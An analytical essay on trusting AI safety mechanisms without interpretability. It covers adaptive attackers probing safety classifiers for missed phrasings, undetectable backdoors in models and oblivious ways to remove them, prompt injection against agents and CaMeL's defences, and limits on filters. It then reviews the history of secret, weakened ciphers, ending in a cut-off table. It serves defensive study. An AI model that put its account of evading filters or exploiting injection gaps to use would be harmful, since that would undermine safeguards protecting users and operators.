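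Robustness analysis requires models that differ enough for their agreement to be informative. The probe and a text classifier seem to pick up different signals, so a verdict of "harmless" from both is better evidence than the same verdict from two text classifiers. But the two are not independent if the probe learned from another classifier's labels, because it may miss the same things that classifier misses.

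A history of success is harder to interpret for a safety classifier than for a medical test. If a test misses a tumor, the patient usually gets worse and somebody finds out, but an attacker who gets past a classifier has good reason to keep quiet. A clean record could mean that the classifier stopped every attack, that nobody made a serious attempt, or that nobody noticed the successful ones. Retraining also makes an old record less informative. For example, Fable 5's record of false alarms no longer applied once Anthropic had retrained its classifier. But general techniques, such as two-stage screening, build up a longer history.

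Chemists and biologists can say which answers would be dangerous, and experienced attackers know where filters tend to fail. Neither group knows what a particular classifier has learned. They can disagree with how it classified a conversation they read, but they will rarely see one it wrongly passed unless the company also samples conversations it did not flag.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks

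Much of the medical case does apply to AI safety mechanisms. A clinical trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows why, provided that later patients resemble those in the trial. Reliability can also depend on the setting. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán describes Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, as successful in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. A safety classifier that works in English may similarly fail in Thai. The remedy in both cases is to test the system where people will use it.

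However, a disease does not choose its symptoms to defeat the test, while an attacker does choose inputs to defeat the filter. This affects what an error rate means. For a fixed set of harmful requests, the rate at which a filter misses them is:

miss rate = sum over all types of request of (share of requests of that type × chance that the filter misses that type)

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common ways to phrase a harmful request, and a filter always catches 999 of them and always misses one. If people choose their phrasing at random, the miss rate is 0.1%. An attacker who finds the missed phrasing can use it every time, which makes the miss rate for that attacker 100%. If the attacker publishes it, the rate also rises for everyone else who uses it. The filter is the same throughout, but the missed phrasing becomes a larger share of requests because people choose it to get past the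 filter.

An attacker who tried the phrasings one by one in random order would need about 500 attempts on average. One who could learn from each refusal might need far fewer. The filter's protection therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker can make, how much they learn from each one, and whether the company notices hundreds of blocked requests from the same account. The reliability of a diagnostic test depends on the test and the patients, but the reliability of a safety filter also depends on the skill, access and persistence of the people trying to get past it.

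The same point strengthens an objection that Humphreys raised against reliabilism in 2020. He argued that a system that is nearly always right can still fail to count as reliable because of "statistically insignificant but serious errors". *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) offers several replies. One is to run the system again under similar conditions. If the error does not recur, it may have been bad luck, and people can keep relying on the system. If it does, the fault is probably systematic and someone needs to investigate. Another reply is to suspend reliance when conditions change. For example, a face-recognition system may be reliable for bare faces but not for masked ones, so its users should stop relying on it at a border where travelers wear masks.

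These replies work less well against an attacker. Attackers will rerun the system and reuse the errors that recur, so even a very rare systematic error can become common. Suspending reliance on the system is also difficult. A border guard can see a mask, but a company often cannot tell that a request comes from an attacker, who may have worded it to look ordinary.

Some medical tools, like AI safety mechanisms, have to work against something that adapts or tries to defeat them. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, so a drug's early trials can become a poor guide, although bacteria do not plan and usually take much longer to adapt than a person trying to get around a safety mechanism. Medical AI has deliberate opponents too. *Robustness in deep learning models for medical diagnostics* (Javed, El-Sappagh and Abuhmed, 2025) examines attacks designed to deceive diagnostic models. AlphaFold2's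 task is easier in this respect, because a protein does not change shape in response to a prediction.

For false alarms, a safety classifier is much like a medical test. Testing it on a good sample of ordinary traffic can predict its false-alarm rate fairly well, because people who want help reading their lab results aren't searching for questions that it will wrongly block. The same testing reveals little about how the classifier will hold up against attackers.

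### Reliability against attackers who adapt

Computational reliabilism can account for attackers if its supporters change what they measure. Durán already defines reliability as a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases, not just a good record so far. For a safety filter, that range has to include the inputs a capable attacker would find. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, warn that attacks cause problems for all four sources of evidence. They suggest that robustness analysis may have to go beyond its standard form and continue for as long as the system is in use.

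The strongest revised version of the view is roughly that people may trust a mechanism for a stated job without knowing what its weights track, if they have good evidence that attackers with a stated level of skill, access and resources will rarely get past it, even when they adapt to it.

How rare misses must be depends on the job. Schmidt and Blatt describe a person who remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays and decides to deposit a check then. The memory is good enough if missing the deposit would mean a small fine, but if it would be disastrous, the person ought to confirm the opening hours. Higher stakes therefore call for stronger evidence as well as a lower miss rate.

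The evidence would have to come mainly from people trying to break the mechanism. They would need to adapt their attacks to how the finished version responds, which a static test does not allow. They would also need at least as much skill, time and access as the attackers the company is worried about. If the company fears that someone will steal the weights, testers with only black-box access cannot show that the mechanism would still work after a theft. Testers would have to test each retrained version and repeat the tests as attack methods improved, even if the mechanism stayed the same.

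Evidence from actual use would help show whether the tests had missed something. A company could have people review a random sample of the conversations that its classifier passed, and pay outsiders who report a way past it. Successful attacks may be too rare to appear in a small sample, so finding none would be only weak evidence that the classifier catches them. How staff use the scores would also matter. Schmidt and Blatt point out that an inexperienced user of a robot may treat the label "door, 100%" as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. A reviewer could make the same mistake with a classifier's score.

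Most people who depend on a safety mechanism cannot judge such evidence themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to assess systems against recognized standards. Developers would give the certifiers a description of the system's main parts and how they work together, along with the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that reliabilism requires some transparency. Anthropic could provide the modest amount they ask for in the case of Constitutional Classifiers++ without being able to explain any of the system's weights.

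Certifiers would still have to decide whether the testers were good enough, which brings back the chain of reasons that Durán and Formanek could not end. They could partly check this by planting a weakness in a mechanism and seeing whether the testers find it without being told where it is. If the testers missed it, their failure to break the real mechanism would be weak evidence that it works. Finding the planted weakness would make that evidence stronger, but only for the kinds of weakness that somebody already knew how to plant.

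## The case for guarantees that do not depend on understanding

A mathematical proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of, which testing cannot do. Supporters of a third view would therefore base safety on a proof about a mechanism's outward behavior, so nobody would have to know what its weights track. According to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, researchers who study weaknesses in trained models mostly use methods that seem to work but lack proofs of soundness. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, told the magazine that this reminds him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s.

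Every proof starts from assumptions. People who rely on a proof about a safety mechanism don't need to know how the mechanism works, but they need good reason to think the proof's assumptions are true.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor is a hidden trigger that lets whoever trained a model change its output on inputs they choose. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine that the US tax authority buys a model to spot fraudulent returns. The model is 90% accurate, but its maker has planted a backdoor, so a tiny change to a fraudulent return, such as writing the address differently, gets it approved. The maker then charges tax evaders to tell them which change to make. Inspecting the model may not help, because in some cases a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect.

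Goldwasser and colleagues propose removing backdoors without looking for them. They compare this to handwashing, an analogy they credit to Or Zamir, who worked on the earlier proof that backdoors can be undetectable. People can't see the germs on their hands, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

The equivalent of washing is to ask the model other questions, chosen at random, and work out the answer to the question that matters from its replies, without using the model's direct answer to that question.

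### Correcting a program that adds wrongly

This idea goes back to research in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate it with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo *n*, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. If *n* is 100, for example, 47 + 71 gives 18. The program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. Suppose it also makes the same mistake whenever it gets the same input, so repeating a question doesn't help.

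To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and calls the program three times:

1. Add *u* to *x*.
2. Subtract *u* from *y*.
3. Add the two results.

The *u* cancels out, because (x + u) + (y − u) = x + y. Suppose *n* is 100 and the program wrongly returns 12 for 47 + 38. If *u* is 71, the user gets the correct answer without asking the program for 47 + 38: the first call gives 18, the second gives 67 (−33 modulo 100), and the third gives 18 + 67 = 85.

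A round of three calls gives the right answer if all three calls are right. Each call has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 3 × 15% = 45%. The round is therefore right at least 55% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three calls are right is 0.85³, or about 61%.

The user then repeats the round with a new *u* each time and takes the most common answer. At 61% per round, the right answer fails to win a majority about 1% of the time after 101 rounds, and about once in 2,000 times after 201. This guarantee holds only if the program is already fairly accurate. If the program were wrong on 21% of inputs, a round would be right only 0.79³ ≈ 49% of the time, and more rounds would no longer guarantee a majority for the right answer.

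A correction like this would fix a filter that catches 999 phrasings of a harmful request but always misses one. It turns a program that is right on most inputs into one that is almost certain to be right on any particular input, including one an attacker picks. Learning that the original program fails on 47 + 38 doesn't help an attacker, because the corrected program will almost certainly get that sum right.

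However, this simple version works only because the errors are scattered at random. An attacker who could choose where they fall might make the program fail on every sum that starts with 47, and then the first call would be wrong whatever *u* was. The methods that Goldwasser and colleagues developed for trained models avoid this by making each question, taken alone, a random draw from all possible inputs.

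### What the proofs cover

Working out one answer from others requires a rule that connects them. For addition, the rule comes from arithmetic. For a trained model, it has to come from the true labels, which are the correct answers the model is supposed to give. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their methods work if the true labels are close to one of these kinds of function:

- **Linear:** a weighted sum of the inputs, plus a constant.
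- **Polynomial:** a sum of terms that may also multiply inputs together, up to a fixed number at a time.
- **Fourier-heavy:** a combination of simple patterns in yes-or-no inputs, in which every pattern that appears has a substantial weight. Short decision trees are an example.

Suppose a model estimates house prices from size and age, and the true prices follow a linear formula. To price one house, the method randomly picks two other possible houses that lie on a straight line with it when all three are plotted by size and age. It has the model price those two, then extends the line through their prices to the first house. It repeats this several times with different pairs and takes the median, so a few planted errors make little difference.

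Extending the line magnifies small errors, more so as the number of input variables grows. In the basic version of the proof, a model with 1,000 input variables must be accurate on most inputs to within one 20,000th of the error the user will tolerate in the corrected answer. A more elaborate version reduces the magnification if no attacker controls the random noise in the true labels. Polynomials magnify errors much more.

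For Fourier-heavy labels, the method produces a complete new model. This model is provably almost the same as the one the buyer would have got by starting from any other equally accurate model, so the original trainer has practically no influence over it.

The proofs assume nothing about the trainer's honesty or the model's weights. The model must be accurate on average, but the buyer can check that on a small random sample. The assumptions are about the task. The true labels must nearly follow the right kind of function, every possible input must be equally likely, and the attacker must not control the labels, which the paper treats as set by nature.

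Language is far from meeting these conditions. Most random strings of words are not requests, and nobody has shown that a simple function can closely approximate the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. Nor does anyone know a rule for telling whether a prompt is harmful from a classifier's outputs on randomly chosen other prompts. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some structure of this kind is necessary, because if the true labels follow no pattern, the buyer can do little better than train a new model from scratch. They call their results preliminary and leave open whether broader kinds of real-world data would work.

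Their approach requires developers to understand the task instead of the model. Developers understand harmful requests well enough to write a constitution for a classifier, but not to define those requests with an equation.

### An earlier guarantee for images

Randomized smoothing is an older method that also treats the model as a closed box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any image classifier, run it on many copies of a picture with random noise added to each, and output the most common label. If one label wins by a wide margin, no sufficiently small change to the picture can alter the result. They proved how small the change has to be:

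R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here *R* is the size of change below which the label is certain to stay the same, σ is the amount of noise, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of noisy copies that get the winning label and the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the shares are 90% and 10%, *R* is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. A change of that size is roughly equivalent to changing 100 pixels by 16 levels each on a scale of 255.

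The formula holds for any classifier, however opaque. In practice, developers have to estimate the shares from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with very high probability rather than with certainty.

The protection reduces accuracy because the noise also hides details that the classifier needs. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, one smoothed classifier labeled 67% of pictures correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a guarantee against changes smaller than 0.5. With enough noise to guarantee some labels against changes of up to 3.0, 44% were labeled correctly, and 12% both correctly and with that guarantee.

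The method fails if the trainer is malicious, because it guarantees only that similar pictures get the same label, not that the label is correct. A malicious trainer can make the model wrong on one picture and on everything close to it. The noisy copies then agree on the wrong label, and the formula guarantees that small changes to the picture won't alter it. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this barely affects the model's average accuracy, so a buyer would not notice. Their own method tests the model on inputs from the whole range, where a model that is accurate on average is usually right.

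Smoothing is also poorly suited to defending a text classifier, because it protects against small numerical changes, while an attacker can rewrite the entire request.

### Limiting what a model's output can cause

Engineers can also limit the damage a model does when it is wrong or when an attacker takes control of it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which does this for agents (models that use tools such as email). CaMeL protects them from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read.

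Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague. In CaMeL, one model sees the request but not the notes, and writes a short program to fetch the notes, summarize them and send the result. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary, but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. It can also enforce policies before each use of a tool, such as a rule that private data may go only to people allowed to read it.

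If the notes contain a hidden instruction to forward them to a stranger, it may mislead the second model into writing a bad summary. But the program has no step for emailing a stranger, and nothing in the notes can add one. Nobody needs to understand either model for this limit to hold, because it comes from software that people wrote.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents, using five language models in turn. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Most of that improvement came from older models. Without CaMeL, 36% of attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded, but none of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 did. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still get through.

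CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On a separate set of professional tasks, their completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. CaMeL's optional policies were turned off for these results.

CaMeL completes fewer tasks when its policies are turned on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran it on simulated banking tasks with two language models. With the policies on, it blocked the attack in every run that finished, but completed 37.5% of the tasks when no attack was present. With them off, it completed 67% with one model and 71% with the other, and a few attacks succeeded. The test was small: each agent tried 16 tasks three times. Many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on outside information, such as the amount on a bill, and strict rules against untrusted data block these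 too.

A guarantee of this kind also depends on the software being correct and covering the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives instructions to another, even if CaMeL protects each of them. Text that the first agent handled as untrusted can end up in the second agent's instructions, which the second agent trusts. Every successful attack on CaMeL in their test worked this way. They built an extended version that keeps instructions separate from untrusted data as agents communicate, and no attack succeeded against it. Its completion rate on the professional tasks was about 3 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's.

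Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks data, and noted that nobody has proved that its tracking is sound. They built an alternative in which computer-checked proofs cover the software that runs the agent. Their agent, using GPT-5.2 with its checks on, completed 75% of the banking tasks. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs across three models.

In both of those runs, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A rule based on where data comes from could prevent this only by stopping the agent from acting on files at all. The agent can make exceptions for particular data, but it must choose them before it reads anything from outside. Removing this option blocks the attack but makes the agent less useful. With Qwen3.7-plus, for example, the share of tasks completed fell from 75% to 62.5%.

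CaMeL is a good example of the third view because its designers could state exactly which actions it should prevent. It can't replace a classifier that blocks help with weapons, because in that case the harmful request comes from the user, whom CaMeL trusts, and the answer itself does the harm.

### A limit on what filters can do

For harmful answers, the best-known mathematical result is negative. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some language models accept harmful prompts that no fast filter can tell from harmless ones. Shafi Goldwasser, who worked on the backdoor proofs, is one of the authors. The theorem depends on several conditions:

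- **Cryptography:** Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that take at least a set amount of time to solve, however many computers work on them at once.
- **Speed:** The filter runs much faster than the model it guards.
- **Access:** The filter reads prompts but cannot see the model's weights or internal states.
- **Usefulness:** Harmless prompts are varied, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.

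A revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds the assumption that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography already depends on them. The condition about speed is also realistic, since companies want filters that add little cost or delay. Ball and colleagues cite Llama Guard 4, a filter with about 12 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models have.

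Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the result. The theorem shows only that fast filters cannot protect certain models. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. In 2016, for example, attackers used such a weakness to steal over $60 million through Ethereum, a system for running automatic contracts. The theorem is a strong reason to doubt anyone who promises a fast filter that works for all models, but it does not show how often a particular filter will fail on a particular model.

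Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that read the model's answers, and this one holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But it concerns harm that is hard to recognize, such as a business plan that subtly recommends turning away certain kinds of client. They accept that if harmful answers are easy to recognize, a filter for them is easy to build. Plainly written instructions for making a weapon are probably easier to recognize, at least for a filter trained with experts' help.

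Given the theorem about prompts, developers have two main options. They could use a filter with about as much computing power as the model, but this would be expensive, and they would have to make sure the filter itself was safe. Or they could give the filter access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues favor access and argue that government auditors should have it too.

Greg Gluch, a co-author, told Quanta Magazine that the project began with the question of whether people can align language models from outside "without understanding how they work inside", and that the answer is no. But the theorem limits filters by their speed and access, regardless of what anyone understands. The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ reads the guarded model's activations, so the theorem does not apply to it, even though nobody knows what its weights track. The theorem would apply to a small filter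 that saw only the prompts, even if its designers understood every part of it.

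## What happened to ciphers whose designs were kept secret

Proofs cover only a small part of what safety mechanisms have to do, so people arguing about hidden or unexplained designs often appeal to experience. Ciphers have the longest record. Millions of people relied on ciphers whose designs were kept secret by companies and governments, and researchers later obtained and tested some of them. The results help to check Hall and colleagues' argument that secrecy can slow attackers down but also lets weaknesses survive.

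A cipher scrambles a message using a key, a secret number that the sender and receiver share. Engineers measure its strength in bits. A key of *k* bits has 2^k possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A shortcut reduces the strength. If the best attack on a cipher with a 64-bit key takes as much work as trying 2^40 keys, the cipher has only 40-bit strength. The gap between the advertised and the actual strength shows how much easier the attacker's job is than customers think:

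reduction in work = 2^(advertised bits − actual bits)

In this example the reduction is 2^24, or about 17 million times less work.

### Phone calls and transit cards

Engineers designed the cipher A5/1 in 1987 to prevent eavesdropping on calls over GSM, the European standard for digital mobile phones. The first GSM networks opened in 1991. The design leaked in outline in 1994, and in 1999 Marc Briceno worked out the rest from an ordinary phone. Soon afterwards, *Real Time Cryptanalysis of A5/1 on a PC* (Biryukov, Shamir and Wagner, 2001) showed that a single PC could find the key to a conversation in real time. Biryukov and colleagues noted that about 130 million customers in Europe relied on A5/1 at the time. Another 100 million elsewhere had A5/2, a weaker version for export.

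Even without a shortcut, A5/1 was weaker than its 64-bit key suggested. The Norwegian engineer Jan Arild Audestad, who worked on GSM, recalled that the group first proposed 128 bits. British negotiators wanted 48, while West Germany wanted strong encryption to keep out East German spies. According to Computing's *GSM mobile security was weakened after pressure from the UK*, they compromised on a 64-bit key whose last ten bits were always zero, which left 54 bits. In The Local's *Britain lobbied to weaken security on GSM phones* (2014), Thomas Haug, one of the standard's main architects, said a British delegate had told him that the secret services wanted weaker encryption so they could eavesdrop more easily.

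Callers remained exposed to eavesdropping long after the design of the A5/1 cipher came out. eWeek's *Mobile Phone Encryption Crack Downplayed by GSMA* reported that A5/1 still protected about 80% of the world's mobile calls in 2009, when a team led by Karsten Nohl announced another way to break it. Four years later, a document leaked by Edward Snowden stated that the US National Security Agency (NSA) "can process encrypted A5/1" without the key. West Hawaii Today's *By cracking cellphone code, NSA capable of decoding private conversations* (2013) reported that most phone companies had still not switched to a stronger cipher.

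The MIFARE Classic, a contactless card launched in 1994, used a secret cipher called Crypto1 with a 48-bit key. Transit systems in London, Boston and the Netherlands adopted the card. By 2008 researchers had recovered the design from the chips and found attacks far faster than trying every key. The manufacturer, NXP, sued to stop a Dutch university from publishing the details, and lost. Transit operators then faced the cost of replacing cards they had bought as secure. NXP released a hardened version that still worked with older equipment, but researchers broke that too in 2015. Unlike A5/1, Crypto1 is not known to have been deliberately weakened.

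### Mobile data

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) had a group of experts design GEA-1 in 1998 for GPRS, the service that gave many people their first mobile internet connection from about 2000. Six organizations took part and spent 429 working days on it. The cipher was supposed to have a 64-bit key but also to be generally exportable under the rules of the time. The group's evaluators concluded that it met the export rules and gave "an adequate level of security" against eavesdropping.

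The actual strength of the GPRS cipher GEA-1 was 40 bits. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues obtained the design from an anonymous source and tested whether the weakness could be an accident, in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021). They replaced some of the cipher's components with random ones of the same kind a million times, and no version came close to being as weak as the real one. Christof Beierle compared the odds of such a weakness arising by chance to getting six numbers right in the German lottery twice in a row, in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021). After the research came out, ETSI confirmed that export controls had limited the cipher's strength, in Vice's *Bombshell Report Finds Phone Network Encryption Was Deliberately Weakened*.

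ETSI introduced a successor, GEA-2, about a year after GEA-1, when governments had relaxed the export rules. Beierle and colleagues found no sign that anyone had weakened it deliberately, but they could still break it in about 2^45 steps. Keeping the designs secret had therefore hidden both a deliberate weakness in GEA-1 and what looks like an accidental one in GEA-2.

Håvard Raddum, one of the researchers, told Vice that "millions of users were apparently poorly protected while surfing for years." ETSI barred GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but the team still found it in current Android phones and iPhones in 2021. They considered the remaining risk small because most data had moved to newer networks and had extra encryption.

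### Police radio

Police forces, armies, railways and power companies in more than 100 countries use TETRA, a European radio standard from the 1990s. Most of the standard is public, but ETSI kept its four original ciphers secret and showed them only to manufacturers and others who signed a confidentiality agreement. One of them, TEA1, was for general use. Operators of pipelines, railways and electricity grids adopted it, as did some police and military agencies outside Europe. Crypto Museum says TEA1 was developed in 1996 or 1997, but other accounts give a date a few years earlier.

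Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels recovered three of the ciphers from a Motorola radio and its software (*All cops are broadcasting*, 2023). They found that TEA1 shrinks its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it, which leaves about 281 trillion times fewer keys to try, and they could find a key in less than a minute. The weakness was obvious to anyone who saw the design, so the confidentiality agreements hid it mainly from the people who relied on the radios.

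In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired ETSI's TETRA committee, defended the design to the journalist Kim Zetter. He said export rules had required the shorter key and that even his part of ETSI did not know about it until the designers delivered the cipher. Zetter asked why ETSI had not at least told customers how strong the key really was, even if it kept the design secret. Murgatroyd answered that the ciphers were private. An ETSI spokeswoman added that manufacturers knew and could have advised their customers.

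Murgatroyd also thought that 32 bits would probably have been secure 25 years earlier, but a government with a supercomputer could probably have broken TEA1 when it was new. *SKIPJACK Review* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) reported that one processor of a Cray supercomputer could perform about 89,000 encryptions a second with another cipher, SKIPJACK. At that speed, trying all 2^32 keys would take about 13 hours, while trying all 2^80 would take more than 400 billion years. TEA1 may run faster or slower than SKIPJACK.

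At least one government knew that TETRA radios could be this weak. A leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006 discussed the export of Italian TETRA equipment to Iran and described its encryption as "less than 40-bits", according to Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023). Meijer and colleagues also learned that researchers in Bochum had obtained TEA1 from an anonymous source and had found the same flaw but did not plan to publish it.

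Secrecy seems to have discouraged people from examining even the public parts of TETRA. One of the worst flaws that Meijer and colleagues found affected all the ciphers, and anyone could have spotted it in the published standard. They suspect the secret ciphers had put researchers off studying the system at all, although equipment was also hard to get.

In its reply, ETSI (2023) rejected the word "backdoor" and said it knew of no attacks on working networks. Murgatroyd conceded to Zetter that an intelligence agency would not announce such an attack. ETSI had already designed three replacement ciphers and intended to keep those secret too, as governments had strongly recommended. It changed its mind after security experts, customers and some of its own members criticized the plan, as Zetter reports in *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms*. In October 2023 its TETRA committee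 agreed to publish all seven ciphers. ETSI explained that public scrutiny allows people to find and fix flaws before a cipher is widely used.

Meijer and colleagues had published the designs of the ciphers they recovered, including one called TEA3, before ETSI did. They had noticed an oddity in one of TEA3's tables and could not tell whether it mattered. Murgatroyd said British government cryptographers had assured him it was harmless but had not explained why. Gregor Leander, a cryptographer in Bochum who had worked on the GEA-1 study, examined the table and told Zetter that it was poorly made but that his team could see no way to exploit it. Because the design was public, other researchers could check it themselves, and *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* later presented one such analysis.

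ETSI recommended that existing TEA1 users add another layer of encryption between the sender and receiver. In 2025 researchers extracted one such encryption layer from a Sepura radio and found that it cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits (Schneier, 2025, *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*). Murgatroyd, who had left his post by then, replied in heise online's *Digital public authority radio* that suppliers and customers choose the cipher and key length, and that ETSI has no influence over this. It is unclear how many of those customers knew how strong the encryption they had chosen was.

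### A secret cipher that held up

Skipjack, the cipher in that 1993 review, had a better outcome. The NSA completed an initial design with an 80-bit key in 1987 and classified it. In 1993 the US government proposed using it in the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority recover the key. To reassure the public, officials invited 11 outside experts to examine the cipher. Six declined, and the other five received the full design on condition that they did not reveal it.

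Brickell and colleagues concluded that there was no significant risk of anyone finding a shortcut for breaking Skipjack. They also judged that it would remain secure if its design became known, so it met Kerckhoffs's principle even while it was secret. But their review took only about five weeks. They said that was too short to repeat the NSA's evaluation, so they concentrated on how the agency had designed and tested the cipher, and ran some tests of their own with help from NSA staff.

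The NSA published Skipjack in 1998. Cryptographers soon found a shortcut for a version with 31 of its 32 rounds, the repeated steps that scramble a message, but it was only slightly faster than trying every key. Nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. The five reviewers were right, although outsiders could not check their conclusion for five years.

The Clipper system did have a serious flaw, but it was in the mechanism for police access, not the cipher. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could block that access and still use the encryption. Brickell and colleagues had left the mechanism for a later report because it was still under development.

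The purpose of the secrecy may explain why Skipjack did better than GEA-1 and TEA1. The government planned to use stored keys for its own access, so it did not need the cipher to be weak. It kept the design secret to stop people from building compatible devices without police access, and to protect classified design methods. GEA-1 and TEA1 had to be weak to satisfy export rules, and secrecy hid this from customers. Insiders had approved both Skipjack and GEA-1, so outsiders could not rely on insiders' approval alone to tell a strong cipher from a weak one.

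### Public designs with unexplained numbers

Two other cases resemble opacity more closely, because outsiders could read the whole design but did not know why it contained certain numbers. IBM designed the first, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), with advice from the NSA. The US government published it for comment in 1975 and made it the government's standard cipher in 1977. DES relies on eight substitution tables, each of which replaces six bits with four. The tables were public, but IBM did not publish its rules for choosing the entries, and some cryptographers suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables.

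In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers. DES resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, explained in 1994 that the designers had known about the method 20 years earlier and had chosen the cipher's tables to withstand it. They had kept their reasons secret because disclosing them would have revealed the method, which also worked against other ciphers.

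The main weakness in DES was its 56-bit key, whose length was public. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned in 1977 that it was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days. Organizations that still used DES had to pay to replace it, but they had had two decades of warning.

The second case, Dual_EC_DRBG, is a method of generating random numbers, which software uses to make keys. The US standards agency NIST approved it in 2006, with security levels of up to 256 bits. It contains two constants whose origin the standard did not adequately explain. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a related secret number and used it to predict the generator's output. Nobody could tell from the constants whether anyone had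 such a number.

In 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, and people suspected that Dual_EC was one of them. NIST advised people to stop using it and later withdrew it. The network equipment company Juniper had used Dual_EC with a different constant in its firewalls. In 2015 Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with its software, and outside researchers found that the intruder had replaced that constant, which exposed Juniper's customers to whoever had made the change.

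DES and Dual_EC looked similar to outsiders because both had a public design, unexplained numbers and the NSA's involvement. IBM's explanation vindicated the DES tables, but nobody has convincingly explained the Dual_EC constants. To avoid this problem, cryptographers now often take constants from a source the designer could not have rigged, such as the digits of π. The developers of a learned mechanism cannot release an explanation as IBM did, because nobody has one.

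### Designs that were public from the start

NIST replaced DES through an open competition. It announced its plans in 1997, and the next year it accepted 15 designs, which the entrants had to publish and explain. Entrants then tried to break each other's ciphers. At the first conference, in August 1998, rivals found serious weaknesses in Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, on the day of its presentation. The weaknesses did the public almost no harm, because nobody was relying on Magenta. In 2000 NIST chose a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001.

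Nobody has proved that AES is secure. Its designers could show that it resists some known kinds of attack, but not that no shortcut exists. People trust it mainly because skilled cryptographers have had strong reasons to break it and have failed. The best-known attack on full AES with a 128-bit key, published in 2011, takes about 2^126 steps, which is roughly a quarter of the work of trying every key and still far beyond any computer. AES users therefore rely largely on tests, which supporters of computational reliabilism would accept, but the testers also knew what every part of the cipher was for.

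Researchers can miss a fatal flaw in a public design for years. David Jao and Luca De Feo published SIDH in 2011 as a way for two parties to agree on a key that even a quantum computer could not work out. A system based on it, SIKE, reached the fourth round of NIST's competition for quantum-resistant methods. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the version meant to be about as strong as AES with a 128-bit key, using a program that took about an hour on one processor core.

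SIDH had been public for 11 years, but the attack used a 1997 theorem from a branch of geometry that few cryptographers knew. How long a design has been public is therefore a poor measure of scrutiny unless people with the right knowledge have examined it. Few users suffered, because companies had tried SIDH only in experiments. Google and Cloudflare, for example, had combined it with a conventional method that would still have protected the data.

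### What the record can show

The table compares the nine main cases. "Actual strength" reflects the best attacks that researchers have published.

| Design | In use from | Design public | Advertised strength | Actual strength | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5/1 | 1991 | 1994 in outline, 1999 in full | 64 bits | At most 54 bits; a PC could find the key by 2000 | Phone users |
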